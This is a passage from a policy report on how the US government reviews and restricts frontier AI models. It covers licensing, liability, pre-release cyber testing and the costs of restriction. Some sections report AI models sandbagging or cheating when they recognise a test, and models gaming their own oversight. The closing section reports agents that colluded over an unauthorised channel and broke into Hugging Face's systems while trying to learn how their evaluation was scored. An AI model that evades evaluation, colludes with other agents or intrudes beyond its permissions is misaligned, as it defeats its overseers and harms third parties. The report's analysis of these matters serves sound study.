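In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner makes the fullest case that the framework is voluntary in name only. He accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a model, and even that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate or that another administration might have done the same. He objects that the president now decides, without a statute or published rules, which standards models must meet, who gets them early and when the public may have them.

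Conner argues that under a secret approval process, officials could approve the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and leave out its Democratic counterpart, and nobody outside the process would know. They could also demand changes to a model's political answers as a condition of release. Conner considers this plausible because the president has already issued an order against "woke AI". There is no public evidence that officials have done either, but secrecy also prevents them from showing that they have been fair. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump. That does not show that OpenAI received better treatment, but published criteria would make it easier to dismiss the suspicion that it did.

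People close to the process also doubt that companies can refuse. Industry executives told Ramkumar that skipping the review would be risky, especially if someone raised a safety concern afterwards. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calls the arrangement "soft compliance". *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports her view that a company cannot realistically decline once the White House decides that its model threatens national security.

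The administration can answer that the executive order disclaims licensing and that the White House says it neither approved nor disapproved GPT-5.6's release. The withheld messages weaken that answer with respect to early access, because officials were clearing customers by name. The evidence on release itself is more mixed. The June order punished a company that had let the government test its model but resisted a demand after release, so it does not show what would happen to a company that declined testing altogether.

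"De facto licensing" is a fair description of the pressure on the three leading developers, but the arrangement may be worse for them than a licence because it gives them less assurance. An airline with a certificate knows which rules it has to follow to keep it. Anthropic, by contrast, cooperated before the release and still lost the model three days later.

Large companies may still prefer this process. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* argues that the executive order could strengthen both the White House and the biggest developers. The order leaves "trusted partner" undefined and doesn't limit how long early access can last, so a few firms could keep the best models among themselves indefinitely. The law firm A&O Shearman was already advising companies to approach agencies early to improve their chances of becoming partners. Smaller companies have less access to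 officials, so praise from OpenAI is weak evidence that the process works for everyone.

Conner wants Congress to require disclosure and court review whenever an administration restricts a model, whichever law it uses. That would prevent officials from avoiding the safeguards by using export controls. He also suggests letting Congress override a restriction. The president's veto would weaken this check, because under *INS v. Chadha* (1983) Congress can reverse such a decision only by passing a law.

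### The free-market case against any gate

Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also criticises the administration, but he opposes formal licensing. He expects the companies it regulates to capture the agency and politicians to use it against companies they dislike. Even so, in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse* (Londoño, 2026), he compares the present process unfavourably with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines. The FDA has to decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks, and Congress oversees it. Anthropic had to negotiate in private, and nobody outside knows what made its models too dangerous or what made them safe enough to return. Londoño calls this "a licensing system in disguise" and says that its informality leaves companies with almost no way to dispute a decision.

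Turner Loesel of the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, objected to a review process in May, when the White House was still considering one. In *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026), he argues that mandatory approval gives officials leverage over developers. A developer that has spent billions on a model earns little from it until release, so it will concede a great deal to an official who can delay it. Officials might at first ask for proof that the model will not help with cyberattacks, but a later administration could ask why it disagrees with federal policy.

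Loesel points to China, where the government began requiring platforms to register their algorithms in 2022 and, a year later, required security assessments for public AI services. Regulators then started withholding registration until a model's answers conformed to "core socialist values". Officials can turn a registry into a licensing system this way without formally creating one. China is a poor guide to how likely that is in the United States, where a company can challenge a demand about speech in an independent court. But the company must be willing to sue, and a developer waiting for permission may prefer to give in quietly.

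The June order is a problem for the argument that the government would lack leverage over AI companies without a mandatory approval step. Officials used export controls to obtain concessions from Anthropic even though no approval law existed. Londoño recognises this problem, saying that an administration needs only some legal tool it can use against a company. He asks Congress for a process confined to significant risks, with clear limits on officials. This brings him closer to supporters of a blocking power than his opposition to licensing suggests, because both want a statute defining when the government may act. They differ mainly over whether every advanced model should have to wait for approval, as the MONITOR Act would require.

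### Voluntary tests, existing law and liability

Loesel would rely on the tests that CAISI already runs when developers agree. He cites a proposal by Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, and Kevin Frazier, a Cato scholar, for companies to share models with materially new abilities a few weeks before release. Officials could then warn the owners of vulnerable systems without delaying the release. This needs no new law, but it resembles what Anthropic did before releasing Fable. Voluntary testing would need a limit on what officials can do with the results to give companies the security Loesel wants.

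Google has proposed something similar for audits. Its plan would create an independent body, with industry support and federal oversight, to verify companies' voluntary safety audits. Congress would update existing laws to deal with particular harms, such as those to children. Frazier also points to Utah, which lets companies test AI products under closer supervision in what it calls a regulatory sandbox.

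Many free-market thinkers see letting courts deal with harm after it happens as the main alternative to approval. Adam Thierer defends this approach in his book *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). A developer may release what it likes but remains subject to the law on fraud, defective products and negligence. In a negligence case, the person harmed has to show that the developer's failure to take reasonable care caused the damage. American courts have begun to apply such rules to AI. In the Florida case over a teenager's suicide, the judge let the family argue that the chatbot app was a defective product.

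Liability has an advantage where governments know less than companies. A regulator has to understand a model before it can set sensible conditions, but a court does not need that understanding in advance. The threat of damages encourages the developer, which knows the most about the model, to decide which precautions are worth paying for. Lawsuits also reveal information, because claimants can demand internal documents. Basu notes a New York Times report that leaders at OpenAI dismissed safety warnings from their own staff, months before the company's models broke into other organisations' systems. A claimant would want that kind of evidence to prove negligence.

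This works best when a developer's own system harms an identifiable victim, as in the break-in at Hugging Face. Even then, existing law has gaps. The main federal hacking statute requires someone to have acted intentionally or knowingly, which is hard to show when a model breaks into a network that nobody told it to enter. A civil negligence claim fits such cases better.

Cases of misuse are harder. If a criminal uses a jailbreak to attack a hospital, the developer will blame the criminal. It may also argue that the attacker could have got the same help from another model, as Anthropic argued about the results in Amazon's report. The hospital might then be unable to prove that the developer's failure made any difference.

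### Can liability deter a catastrophe?

Damages cannot restore lives, and no company can compensate for a large enough disaster. This weakens the incentive to prevent one, because a developer that would go bankrupt after $100 billion in claims loses no more money if the harm is 20 times as large. Economists call such a company "judgment-proof".

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a release has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $2 trillion in harm, for an expected harm of $2 billion. If the developer can pay at most $100 billion, its expected damages are only $100 million. A $200 million precaution that halved the risk would reduce expected harm to the public by $1 billion but reduce the developer's expected damages by only $50 million, so a developer that considered only its own costs would not buy it.

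OpenAI was reportedly seeking investment in September at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, but much of that value depends on future profits and would shrink quickly after a catastrophe, just when the victims needed the money. Defenders of liability therefore can't rely on the leading developers' size alone to show that victims would be compensated. Executives and investors would also lose their fortunes and reputations, which may make them more careful than the example assumes, although the same risk did not stop banks from taking ruinous risks before 2008.

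Compulsory insurance is another reply. An insurer could charge careless developers more and demand better safeguards. The United States has required nuclear plant operators to insure against accidents since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The system now provides about $16 billion of cover, partly from a pool that all reactor operators pay into, and limits what operators owe beyond that. This precedent supports liability for AI, but not as a replacement for approval, because nuclear plants also need a federal licence.

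In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that courts impose punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, when a smaller accident shows that a developer risked a much larger one. The developer would then pay for the catastrophic risk while it still had money and the victims were still alive to sue.

In the example, suppose the same flaw also has a 2 percent chance of causing a smaller accident that costs $100 million. The developer's limited wealth leaves $1.9 billion of expected harm unpaid. To recover that from the smaller accident, a court would have to award punitive damages of $95 billion, which the developer could just afford but which is 950 times the compensation. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that few punitive awards above a single-digit multiple of the compensation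 would be constitutional. A punitive award of nine times the compensation would raise the developer's total expected damages to about $120 million. Halving both risks would then save it $60 million, still far less than the $200 million precaution.

Weil's proposal also depends on smaller accidents happening first. The July break-ins suggest that some dangers do appear this way, but a model might help someone make a pathogen without any smaller accident beforehand. Liability is therefore a good reason to leave ordinary harms to the courts, but a much weaker reason to deny the government any power to stop a release that could kill thousands of people. A narrow emergency power of the kind Londoño's statute might contain would cover such a release without requiring approval for every other model.

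## Can tests before release show in time what a model can do?

An emergency power to stop a release is useful only if officials learn of the danger early enough. MONITOR's approval requirement, SAFE's government evaluators, a larger CAISI and the White House's voluntary framework all rest on the assumption that testers can learn enough about a model in the days or weeks before customers get it. Government testing in 2026 partly supports that assumption. Testers have found dangerous hacking abilities quickly and cheaply, but it is much harder to show that a model lacks an ability or will behave well once people use it.

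### UK AISI's hardest simulated network

UK AISI measures hacking ability partly with cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model must break into without human help. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. The model succeeded in three of ten attempts. The simulated company was small and weakly defended, and UK AISI had built a route into its network for models to find.

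A harder range called Zero Energy took the institute five months to design, build and secure. It simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research, and has stronger security than The Last Ones and no planted attack route. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), the security firm SpecterOps helped build the range and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, gives results for three OpenAI models.

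| Model | Completed runs in which it succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Luck is a poor explanation for 12 successes in a row, because a model that succeeds 78 percent of the time would have only about a 1 in 20 chance of achieving that.

UK AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical" for hacking, the top level of its safety framework. OpenAI gives that rating to a model that can, by itself, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. Zero Energy tests something closer to this second criterion.

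The security firm Irregular tested how well GPT-6 Astra could find unknown flaws in real software and hardware, with more mixed results. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded on 63 percent of easy challenges and 39 percent of hard ones, but solved none in the top "Elite" category. A government that saw only one of these evaluations could view the model quite differently depending on which one it saw.

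Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several conditions that limit the Zero Energy result. UK AISI tested the models without the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use, so the result doesn't show what an ordinary customer could get from them. The range had automated security controls but no staff watching for intruders, so the test could not show whether the models would escape notice. A setup error also gave them more initial access to internal systems than UK AISI intended. They had no login details, but they effectively began with a foothold inside the network. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, which left fewer ways in but less to search.

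UK AISI still calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", since the models may be able to do more than the range required. The result also does not show whether they could do as much against a real company. DSIT and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026) had warned in June that tests in artificial environments give a limited understanding of real use.

The timing of UK AISI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra is encouraging for supporters of pre-release testing. The tests ran from 10 to 13 November, and those four days were evidently enough to find a serious ability before the public had the model. OpenAI published its safety report on 17 November. According to Thesis9, OpenAI launched the model with tighter safeguards for riskier hacking requests and extra vetting for users who wanted broader access. The order of events does not establish that UK AISI's findings prompted those measures.

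### Tests of Chinese models

CAISI published its evaluation of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, almost five weeks after Z.ai released the model on 14 August. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that CAISI ranked it as the most capable open-weight model at hacking. They work at Anthropic and ran their own tests, in which simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time.

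Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so its opinion of those safeguards needs checking, but others have confirmed that GLM-5.3 is good at hacking. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the model completed three of Irregular's 13 attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

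All four groups found that the model had substantial hacking ability, and they published after Z.ai had released the weights. Their work could help defenders decide what to fix first, but it could not affect the release.

Britain and the United States have also tested models together. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published on 23 July, compares a Chinese model with others on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a known vulnerability into a working attack. A shared benchmark lets both governments compare models, and the public argument over Fable lacked such a comparison. NIST records that the two institutes had already jointly evaluated a model before its release, when CAISI still had its old name. Joint work saves effort, but two governments that rely on the same benchmark will both miss whatever it fails to measure.

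### How long testers need

GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took almost two days. UK AISI can run many attempts at once, so 12 attempts need not take 12 times as long as one. But it can't shorten the time needed to study the first attempts, improve the model's instructions and tools, and try again. A tester with three days' access might complete only one round of attempts.

A short test can prove that a model is dangerous much more easily than it can prove that a model is safe, because a model that fails may still have the ability being tested. UK AISI noted that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more computing or different instructions. Suppose a model can break into a network in one attempt out of ten. It would fail 12 attempts in a row 28 percent of the time, and a tester might then report that it lacked the ability. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, 100 attempts would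 cost less than $17,000, which a criminal group could afford, and at least one would almost certainly succeed.

### Access to the model and its safeguards

Testers need access to both the version without safeguards and the version on sale, and UK AISI's December result covers only the version without safeguards. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in OpenAI's own set of hacking jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but about one request in 12 still got through. OpenAI also monitors accounts, so someone who keeps trying may lose access before finding a request that works. An outside tester would have to attack the whole system, including the monitoring, to learn how often OpenAI cuts off access in time.

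Even extensive testing of safeguards can miss a weakness, as Amazon's jailbreak of Fable showed. A developer may also sell several versions of a model. OpenAI gives approved security users a version of GPT-6.2 that refuses fewer hacking requests, so testing only the ordinary version would leave out the version most useful to someone who stole an approved user's account.

### Models that recognise a test

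*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) points out that some models can tell when they are being tested and change their behaviour, which can distort the results. A model might look less capable than it is by deliberately doing badly at a dangerous task, or more capable by finding a way to cheat. It might also behave well only because it has recognised the test.

Testers have had some success catching this. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how METR used AI to review the written reasoning that OpenAI's GPT-5 produced while working. METR concluded that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, and found many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about the model, which made METR more confident that its results were not misleading. METR could not have done this work with only the access a customer gets. The method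 also assumes that a model's written reasoning reveals what drives its actions, which may not hold for later models.

Deliberate failure cannot explain the Zero Energy result, because a model that breaks into a network has shown that it can. A successful break-in therefore proves much more than good behaviour in a test does. Cheating could still inflate a success, so testers have to read the records and check how the model got in. UK AISI's setup error shows that a model may benefit from an opening that nobody meant to leave.

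### Changes after the test

A developer can improve a model after outsiders have tested it. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three. That difference alone is weak evidence, because if the two versions were equally good, the newer one would get at least six of their nine combined successes almost one time in five by chance. But the newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had solved, in three of ten attempts. UK AISI's first result was therefore probably out of date, even though the model's name had not changed.

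Safeguards change too, sometimes for the better, as when Anthropic added a classifier to Fable. Customers also connect models to new tools and give them permissions that no tester tried. Users can retrain open-weight models to remove their refusals, and the developer cannot reverse that.

### Thirty days, six months and METR's trend

New models can make a test result less useful even if the tested model never changes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November METR report by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), measures progress by time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The tasks are mostly software work. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer, harder tasks. Kinniment and colleagues find that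 horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with the roughly seven months METR (2026) had earlier found for 2019 to 2025.

Growth over any period is 2 raised to the number of doublings in it. A 30-day review lasts 0.99 months, or 0.27 of a doubling, so growth during the review is 2^0.27, or about 1.2 times. The table uses the same calculation for a six-month rulemaking and for the 18 months before most of the SAFE AI Act would start.

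| | 30-day review | Six-month rulemaking | 18-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doublings, at one every 3.6 months | 0.27 | 1.67 | 5 |
| Growth in the longest horizon | 1.2 times | 3.2 times | 32 times |
| What a 27-hour horizon would become | 33 hours | 86 hours | 864 hours |
| Growth at the earlier seven-month pace | 1.1 times | 1.8 times | 5.9 times |

The 18-month column extends a recent trend a long way and could easily be wrong, so the other two columns are more useful. A 30-day review would do little to make a test result out of date, because the best competing models would improve by about a fifth in that time, which is less than METR can reliably measure. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

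If an agency took six months to write a rule based on the best model available at the start, the best model at the end would handle tasks about three times as long. If the rule named a particular test, most new models might by then get the same result on it, and the test would no longer separate the dangerous ones from the rest.

Critics have questioned METR's figures on several grounds:

- ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long humans take on the tasks. The doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, although the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 10 percent error in the doubling time would put six-month growth between 2.9 and 3.6 times.
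- Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Early doublings therefore exaggerated progress. Above 30 minutes, each doubling adds a more even amount of difficulty.
- Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares estimates based on METR's horizons with company data on real work. At an 80 percent success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict.

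Naam's comparison is the most serious of these for a regulator. It suggests that the 27-hour figure does not show that AI can do an ordinary job of that length alone, and that abilities in messy real work may be growing more slowly. But many government tests are more like METR's tasks than like office work, since they have a clear goal and an answer that testers can check. Those tests probably become outdated at about the pace METR measured.

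Hacking tests have become outdated about that fast. In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months, then shortened that estimate to 4.7 months in February, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At the faster rate, task length would have slightly more than doubled in the five months it took to build the Zero Energy range. UK AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

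Open-weight models can also catch up with closed ones before a slow rulemaking ends. The Decoder reports that UK AISI compared models on 70 hacking tasks and found that two Chinese open-weight models matched closed models from four to five months earlier. UK AISI warned that this gap might not hold for the larger jumps that came with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If it does hold, a six-month rulemaking that starts when a closed model first shows a dangerous ability could end after an open-weight model with the same ability is available for anyone to download.

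### Does disclosure stop helping?

In the paper mentioned above, published in April 2026, Tony Rost makes a more fundamental objection. Oversight assumes that the overseer can independently judge what it oversees. Rost argues that this assumption weakens as AI becomes more capable than its overseers, and that at some point the usual remedy of forcing companies to disclose more stops working.

The paper compares six arrangements for overseeing AI and orders them by how far the AI's abilities exceed the overseer's. COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, is near the bottom. Its maker keeps the method secret, but anyone with statistical training could assess it if a court ordered disclosure. UK AISI and the AI companies' voluntary commitments are at the top. Rost argues that at this level a model may game its own evaluation or form part of the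 process meant to oversee it, and that even full access to its weights and training logs would not solve the problem.

Rost offers this as a hypothesis and acknowledges its weaknesses. He scored all six arrangements himself, and he cannot tell whether oversight of the most capable models is weak because they are so capable or because companies designed weak commitments. He says it would count against the hypothesis if disclosure could end the secrecy around a highly capable system.

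UK AISI's December result comes close to that finding. Access to a version without safeguards let the institute learn something important about one of the world's most capable models. Its staff did not have to be better hackers than the model to check whether it had reached its goal. METR's work on GPT-5 is also awkward for Rost, since answers from OpenAI and access to the model's reasoning helped METR with the problem of a model gaming its tests. Much of the secrecy at the frontier is still ordinary commercial secrecy, such as Anthropic's redactions from METR's October assessment.

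The October assessment also partly supports Rost. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's researchers were as uncertain as METR about what it showed overall. The Anthropic researchers had every document, so more disclosure could not have resolved their uncertainty. METR had warned in 2025 that its approach to GPT-5 would need considerable work as models became more capable.

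Rost's argument therefore fits some questions about a model better than others. Disclosure and access still work well for finding out whether a model can do a dangerous task, if people can recognise success. They work less well for finding out what a model would do when it believed nobody was watching, or how much it is speeding up research that few outsiders understand. Since one model can raise both kinds of question, ranking whole systems of oversight by the model's ability hides this difference. Rost's argument will become stronger if models start doing dangerous work that humans cannot check.

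### What to test first and what to monitor

| Question about a model | What a test before release can settle | What still needs monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Can it do a particular dangerous task? | Yes, if it succeeds and testers check how | Whether updates and new tools make it better |
| Does it lack that ability? | Only for the time, computing and methods the testers used | Whether others succeed where testers failed |
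| Does it offer attackers anything new? | Yes, on the day of the test, by giving older and open-weight models the same tasks | How soon other models catch up |
| Do its safeguards stop known jailbreaks? | Yes, if testers get the version that customers will use | New jailbreaks |
| Will it behave well with real permissions? | Partly, with access to its reasoning and records of internal use | Its actions over long tasks |
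| How will people misuse it? | Very little | Usage logs and reports from victims |

A 30-day review is long enough to look for known dangers, compare a model with its competitors and test its safeguards against known attacks. More time would make sense when a model narrowly fails a test or when testers suspect that it is performing below its ability. Approval should apply only to the version tested, so that a large gain in ability or a major change to the safeguards leads to another test. Officials should not treat a pass as proof of safety, because it often shows only that the testers found no danger.

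Monitoring depends on evidence that developers hold, such as usage logs and records of failed jailbreaks. A regulator without a right to see that evidence would learn about many problems only when they became public. For open-weight models, even the developer has no logs from copies that other people run. Most evidence that could affect the release of these models has to come from testing them beforehand, and CAISI had no chance to test GLM-5.3 before its release.

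## What mistaken restrictions and mistaken permissions cost

Tests leave officials uncertain about a model, so how cautious they should be depends partly on how much harm they would do by wrongly restricting or permitting it. The main evidence on restriction comes from the shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 and Italy's block on ChatGPT in 2023. The main evidence on permission comes from the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 and cyberattacks by people using AI.

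### Users and customers during the shutdown

Fable had been public for only three days when Anthropic withdrew it, but people had adopted it quickly. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) uses data from a service that routes requests from companies' software to many developers' models. Within four days, the service was handling 22 requests to Fable for every 100 to Anthropic's established model, Opus 4.8.

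*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), an August paper from the University of Surrey, reports that some of those companies had to stop in the middle of a job. ServeTheHome's *Anthropic Halts Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes one software project that the shutdown "stopped in its tracks". These are anecdotes, and nobody seems to have added up the hours or money that users lost. Anthropic's other models stayed online, so most people could fall back on a weaker one.

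Data on market share give a broader picture but are hard to interpret. On Vercel's service, Anthropic's share of spending fell from 65 percent in May to 61 percent in June, but it was also about 61 percent in April. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a post on a personal website, uses weekly figures from OpenRouter, a similar service, and measures traffic in tokens, the pieces of text that models process. The table shows the post's figures, along with Anthropic's traffic and the Chinese total, which are calculated from them.

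| | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status of Fable | Not yet released | Online for three days | Offline | Offline |
| All traffic, in trillions of tokens | 24 | 29 | 32 | 32 |
| Anthropic's traffic, in trillions of tokens | 4.6 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 5.6 |
| Anthropic's share | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| Share of Z.ai's GLM models | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| Share of the five Chinese developers listed, including Z.ai | 66.8% | 67.6% | 67.2% | 65.8% |

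The post concludes that GLM took most of the share Anthropic lost. But Z.ai released GLM-5.2 within days of the order, at about a fifth of Opus 4.8's price, and would probably have won customers anyway. The combined share of the Chinese developers fell slightly during the shutdown, so GLM may have taken much of its traffic from other Chinese models. An older version of GLM already had nearly 2 percent of traffic in early June, according to the post's daily figures. Anthropic's traffic at the end of the month was still about a fifth higher than before Fable's release.

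A better test would compare customers who had used Fable with similar customers who had not. Without that comparison, the figures are consistent with a small loss of customers or with none.

### Anthropic's revenue and value

*How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) compares FutureSearch's forecasts from before and after the order. The central forecast for Anthropic's annual revenue rate in May 2027 stayed at $93 billion, but the low end of the range for Anthropic's stock market value 90 days after listing fell from $750 billion to $627 billion. It recovered to about $720 billion once Commerce lifted the controls. These are one forecaster's estimates, but they suggest that the main financial danger was a much longer shutdown. Anthropic went public in November, about four weeks before the central date FutureSearch had forecast during the shutdown.

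Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that the government could take similar action again and damage the company's reputation. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), a Reuters report on the prospectus, gives no figure for revenue lost in June. The prospectus does refer to possible "material revenue losses" from the events of February, when the president told agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk.

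Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, up 45 percent in three months. He considers this slow for Anthropic and suggests several reasons, including stronger competition, a seasonal dip and Fable's data retention, under which Anthropic keeps customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks. His explanation does not mention the shutdown, so the data retention safeguard may have cost Anthropic more business than the order did.

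The order could also have discouraged other developers from releasing models. David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst, predicted a "chilling effect" in Fortune (2026). OpenAI still released GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so any effect on the largest companies was limited. A smaller developer that quietly dropped a project would be much harder to notice.

### Security teams and allied countries

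Cody (2026) argues in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* that the order took a valuable tool from American security teams while leaving GPT-5.5 available to everyone. Before the shutdown, Anthropic's Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in important software. If that took them about two months, at that rate they would have found roughly 2,500 more in the two weeks before Mythos 5 returned to approved organisations.

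The actual loss was probably much smaller. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 only three days before the order, so the partners must have made nearly all their discoveries with the earlier Mythos Preview. Anthropic said the order did not affect its other models, which implies the partners could keep using Mythos Preview. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that AI may already be finding flaws faster than organisations can fix them. If so, a two-week pause in finding new flaws would have delayed few repairs.

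Foreign governments and businesses had less protection than American ones. The order made no exception for allies, and Woodward and Rogoyski note that customers usually had no contractual remedy for a legally required withdrawal. Anthropic was still trying to restore access for its international Glasswing partners four days after approved American organisations got Mythos 5 back. *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026) includes the complaint that Canadians could not use the models while loopholes still let the chips they depend on reach China.

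Woodward and Rogoyski think the lost trust will do more harm than the lost weeks. They compare frontier AI with satellite navigation, where Europe paid for its own Galileo system because the United States, though an ally, could deny it access to GPS. France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight.

Few countries could build their own frontier AI the way Europe built its own satellite navigation system. The United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power used to develop and run frontier models, and foreign AI programmes still depend on American chips. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that smaller countries should instead buy enough computing power to run open-weight or licensed models for their most sensitive work, at a cost of tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars each. The June order would account for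 only part of that spending, because many governments had started AI programmes earlier and domestic computers would also protect them if a developer failed or China restricted its own models.

### Models sold as free of export controls

Competitors tried to benefit from the shutdown. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) cites three launches in June. Z.ai promoted GLM-5.2 as a model that any business could download and run on its own machines. The city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model based on Alibaba's Qwen. In Japan, Sakana AI advertised *Sakana Fugu* as "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

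Graylin and Rosenwasser say all three launches were responses to the order. The order may have influenced the marketing and perhaps the timing, but developers normally need months to build a model. Graylin and Rosenwasser also report that Chinese open-weight models had been gaining share of OpenRouter's traffic since late 2024, when they had less than 2 percent.

Sakana's promise also has limits. According to The Decoder, its Fugu Ultra coordinates models from other companies, so it can switch to another if one becomes unavailable. That protects customers when a government restricts one developer, but if Washington restricted several American developers at once, Fugu would have to rely on whatever models were left.

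### Italy's month without ChatGPT

Italy's block on ChatGPT allowed a better measurement, because programmers elsewhere in Europe kept their access. On 31 March 2023 the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. It objected to how OpenAI collected training data, a recent leak of users' information and the lack of age checks. OpenAI blocked the service in Italy and restored it on 28 April, after adding privacy information, a way to object to the use of personal data and an age check.

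The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied the effect in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), using hourly records of work by more than 8,000 professional programmers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They compared the change in output in Italy with the change in other European countries over the same days. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that changed equally everywhere, such as a GitHub fault, but not of anything else that happened only in Italy that week.

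Kreitmeir and Raschky found that Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days after they lost access to ChatGPT, then recovered. Use of tools for getting around internet blocks also rose. Some programmers had probably regained access, so the recovery does not show that ChatGPT was unimportant.

Their later paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), used daily data on more than 36,000 GitHub users and found that less experienced Italians briefly produced more and better code during the ban, while experienced programmers became less productive at routine tasks. A block can therefore harm some users and help others, at least for a few days, and the 50 percent fall is a poor estimate of the harm a block does to a country.

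These results are hard to apply to 2026. Programmers rely on AI far more than they did in 2023, so a similar block would be more disruptive today. But users who lost Fable could still use other models from Anthropic and its competitors, and most had used Fable for no more than three days.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

No official approved the test that led to the July 2026 break-in, because American law did not require OpenAI to seek approval. The break-in is therefore evidence of the harm that can result from leaving internal testing to the company. Woodward and Rogoyski add that OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test, and that the models obtained login details before reaching Hugging Face's live systems.

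METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents communicated through an unauthorised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI scored the evaluation, not to steal the answers. These numbers show how widely the behaviour spread, but they do not measure the damage to Hugging Face.

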